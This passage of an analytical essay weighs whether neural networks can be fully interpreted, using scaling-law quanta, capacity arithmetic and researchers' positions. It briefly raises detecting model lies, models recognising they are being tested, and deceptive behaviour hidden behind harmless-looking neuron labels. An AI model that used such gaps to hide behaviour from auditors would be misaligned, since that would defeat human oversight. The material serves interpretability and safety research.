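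Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083 in the Pythia language models. At that value, halving the avoidable loss takes about 4,200 times as many quanta. They also looked for quanta directly by grouping 10,000 correct predictions of the smallest Pythia model. They grouped predictions with similar gradients, meaning that training on them would change the weights in similar ways. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The sizes of the groups fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, whereas the scaling law predicts 1.083. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two values are compatible.

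They have very different implications for the length of a description, though. If the power law continues forever, the formula gives these shares:

| Most common quanta described | Share of all uses, exponent 1.083 | Share of all uses, exponent 1.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 46% | 83% |
| 1 million | 70% | 97% |
| 1 billion | 83% | 99.4% |

With the lower exponent, explaining a million quanta would still leave 30% of the uses unexplained. If 8 billion parameters held a million quanta, each would have 8,000 parameters. If they held a billion, the capacity figures imply that each would have about 29 bits, which is enough for a fact but not for much of an algorithm. The rare quanta would therefore have to be mostly facts or very small rules, which are easy to understand one at a time.

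Later work supports parts of the hypothesis. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the hypothesis predicts the effect of model size accurately but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law of subtasks from more basic assumptions, but suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives a power law, rather than assuming one, from the distribution of barriers a network must cross to reach a better algorithm.

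The weakest part of the theory is still its assumption that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces, or quanta. Michaud and colleagues call this probably their riskiest assumption. Predictions of most tokens improved at several model sizes, so each of those tokens would have to depend on several quanta. A smooth process might explain this more simply. The theory also ignores the possibility that some quanta depend on others. Michaud and colleagues write that if their hypothesis is right, understanding a network "reduces to enumerating its quanta". But a complete list may not exist if the hypothesis is wrong.

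### Should anyone attempt the whole thing?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in the online publication AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that a model that takes up terabytes is unlikely to have an explanation of less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If it did, the model could probably be far smaller. They add that a shorter explanation would leave out the edge cases, where many of the risks are. They also cite a 2023 study of the model Chinchilla, in which researchers worked for months to find components involved in a single task. Those components did less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

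The capacity figures strongly support the point about length, since 3.6 gigabytes is 3.6 million times a kilobyte. But few people expect a paragraph to explain a whole model. It can explain one answer, as the swap of Texas for California did for the question about Dallas. People can also understand something too large to hold in mind at once, such as the 6502 processor, if its parts are separate enough to study in turn. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour a top-down search for patterns of activity across many neurons. That may be more practical, but broad patterns leave out edge cases too.

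Google DeepMind's interpretability team also gave up on completeness, but kept many of the field's tools. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from late 2025, describes its move away from ambitious reverse engineering. The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a real safety goal. It recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads the team, points to Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested, in which adding a direction to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

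Nanda once hoped for much more, but according to the introduction to his interview with Robert Wiblin, he now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. In extracts in *Interview: Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says he sees no realistic prospect of understanding enough to give robust guarantees, although the research is already useful for safety.

Most of a model's gigabytes are irrelevant to any one task, so the capacity figures are no obstacle to this approach. Rare failures are a bigger problem. A method for detecting lies could make no mistakes on 10,000 random test cases and still have a true error rate as high as about 1 in 3,300, at the usual 95% confidence level. The test is even weaker evidence about kinds of lies that weren't in it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a different criticism. It describes the older research as a long-term bet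 that understanding will prove useful in ways nobody can specify in advance. That kind of progress is hard to reward with a proxy task chosen beforehand.

Nick Cammarata takes nearly the opposite view. He compares a network to a jigsaw or a crossword, in which every solved part constrains the rest. In extracts in *I Can See Everything*, he argues that understanding the whole network may therefore be easier than understanding only the parts we care about most. Someone who looks for "deception" among thousands of unexplained neurons has little to check the result against. With a full map, they could see which smaller mechanisms contribute to deceptive behaviour. He adds that this might be most of what we need, but calls that idea highly speculative.

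The crossword comparison works for mechanisms that feed into one another, because knowing what the earlier neurons do rules out many explanations of a later one. It works poorly for arbitrary facts, since knowing a million people's birthdays doesn't help you work out the next person's. Crossings also make a crossword easier to solve without making the finished grid any smaller. Cammarata's argument is mainly about the effort of finding a description, while the capacity figures are about its length, so both could be right.

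### What would 0.01% be a percentage of?

In *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. *No One Knows How AI Works* quotes an earlier guess by Dario Amodei of "maybe" 3%, which is at least 300 times as high. Neither estimate means much until we know what it is a percentage of.

Of the 3.6 gigabytes of stored content, 0.01% is 360 kilobytes, about the length of a short novel. How much behaviour 0.01% of a model's skills covers depends on how often those skills are used. Suppose a model has a billion quanta whose frequencies follow the lower exponent in the table. The most common 0.01% would account for about 76% of all uses, while a random 0.01% would account for about 0.01% on average. Researchers tend to study common or simple behaviours, so they have probably explained a larger share of uses than of skills.

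This doesn't show that Hilton is too pessimistic. Knowing that a skill exists is much easier than knowing how the network carries it out, and Lindsey and colleagues said that even their successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The estimate is also compatible with Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B, because a neuron's main function is only a small part of the information needed to predict the model's output.

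### Descriptions that only machines can search

If a complete description is possible, machines will have to write most of it. Cammarata wants AI agents to run very large numbers of experiments on a network's neurons and circuits. He reports that models with trillions of parameters give results similar to those for Qwen3-32B. According to Hindustan Times, it is too early to tell whether his approach will work for the millions of neurons in the leading models.

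Suppose agents write a label of about 15 words, or 100 characters, for each of the 3.3 million poles in Qwen3-32B. The labels would take up 330 megabytes, and reading them would take about 3,300 hours, or some 20 months of full-time work. But at 3.6 bits per parameter, the model has a capacity of 14.4 gigabytes, over 40 times the size of the labels. Unless the model uses very little of that capacity, the labels can't be a complete description. A reader might learn from a label that a neuron responds to the Titanic, for example, but not exactly how much the neuron raises the score of every possible next word.

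Agents could add those details and record how the neurons interact, until the description was complete but far too long for anyone to read. Being complete and machine-readable wouldn't be enough for it to count as understanding, because the file of weights is already both. A better test is whether someone can ask about a new case and get a correct prediction of what the network will do, without running it. Engineers often understand large programs this way. They don't remember all the code, but they can search for the relevant part, read it and predict what a change will do.

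This works for programs partly because most questions involve only a few parts. A searchable description of a network could show which neurons promote the word "John", and a person could check the answer by switching those neurons off. It would help much less in ruling out a hidden behaviour, because a search for suspicious labels would miss a combination of neurons with harmless-looking labels, such as "pointed objects" and "socks".

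People would also have to trust entries they had never read. If they checked a random sample of 300 labels and all were correct, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all the labels were wrong. For Qwen3-32B, about 33,000 labels could still be wrong. Using a second AI system to check the rest would help only if it didn't make the same mistakes as the first.
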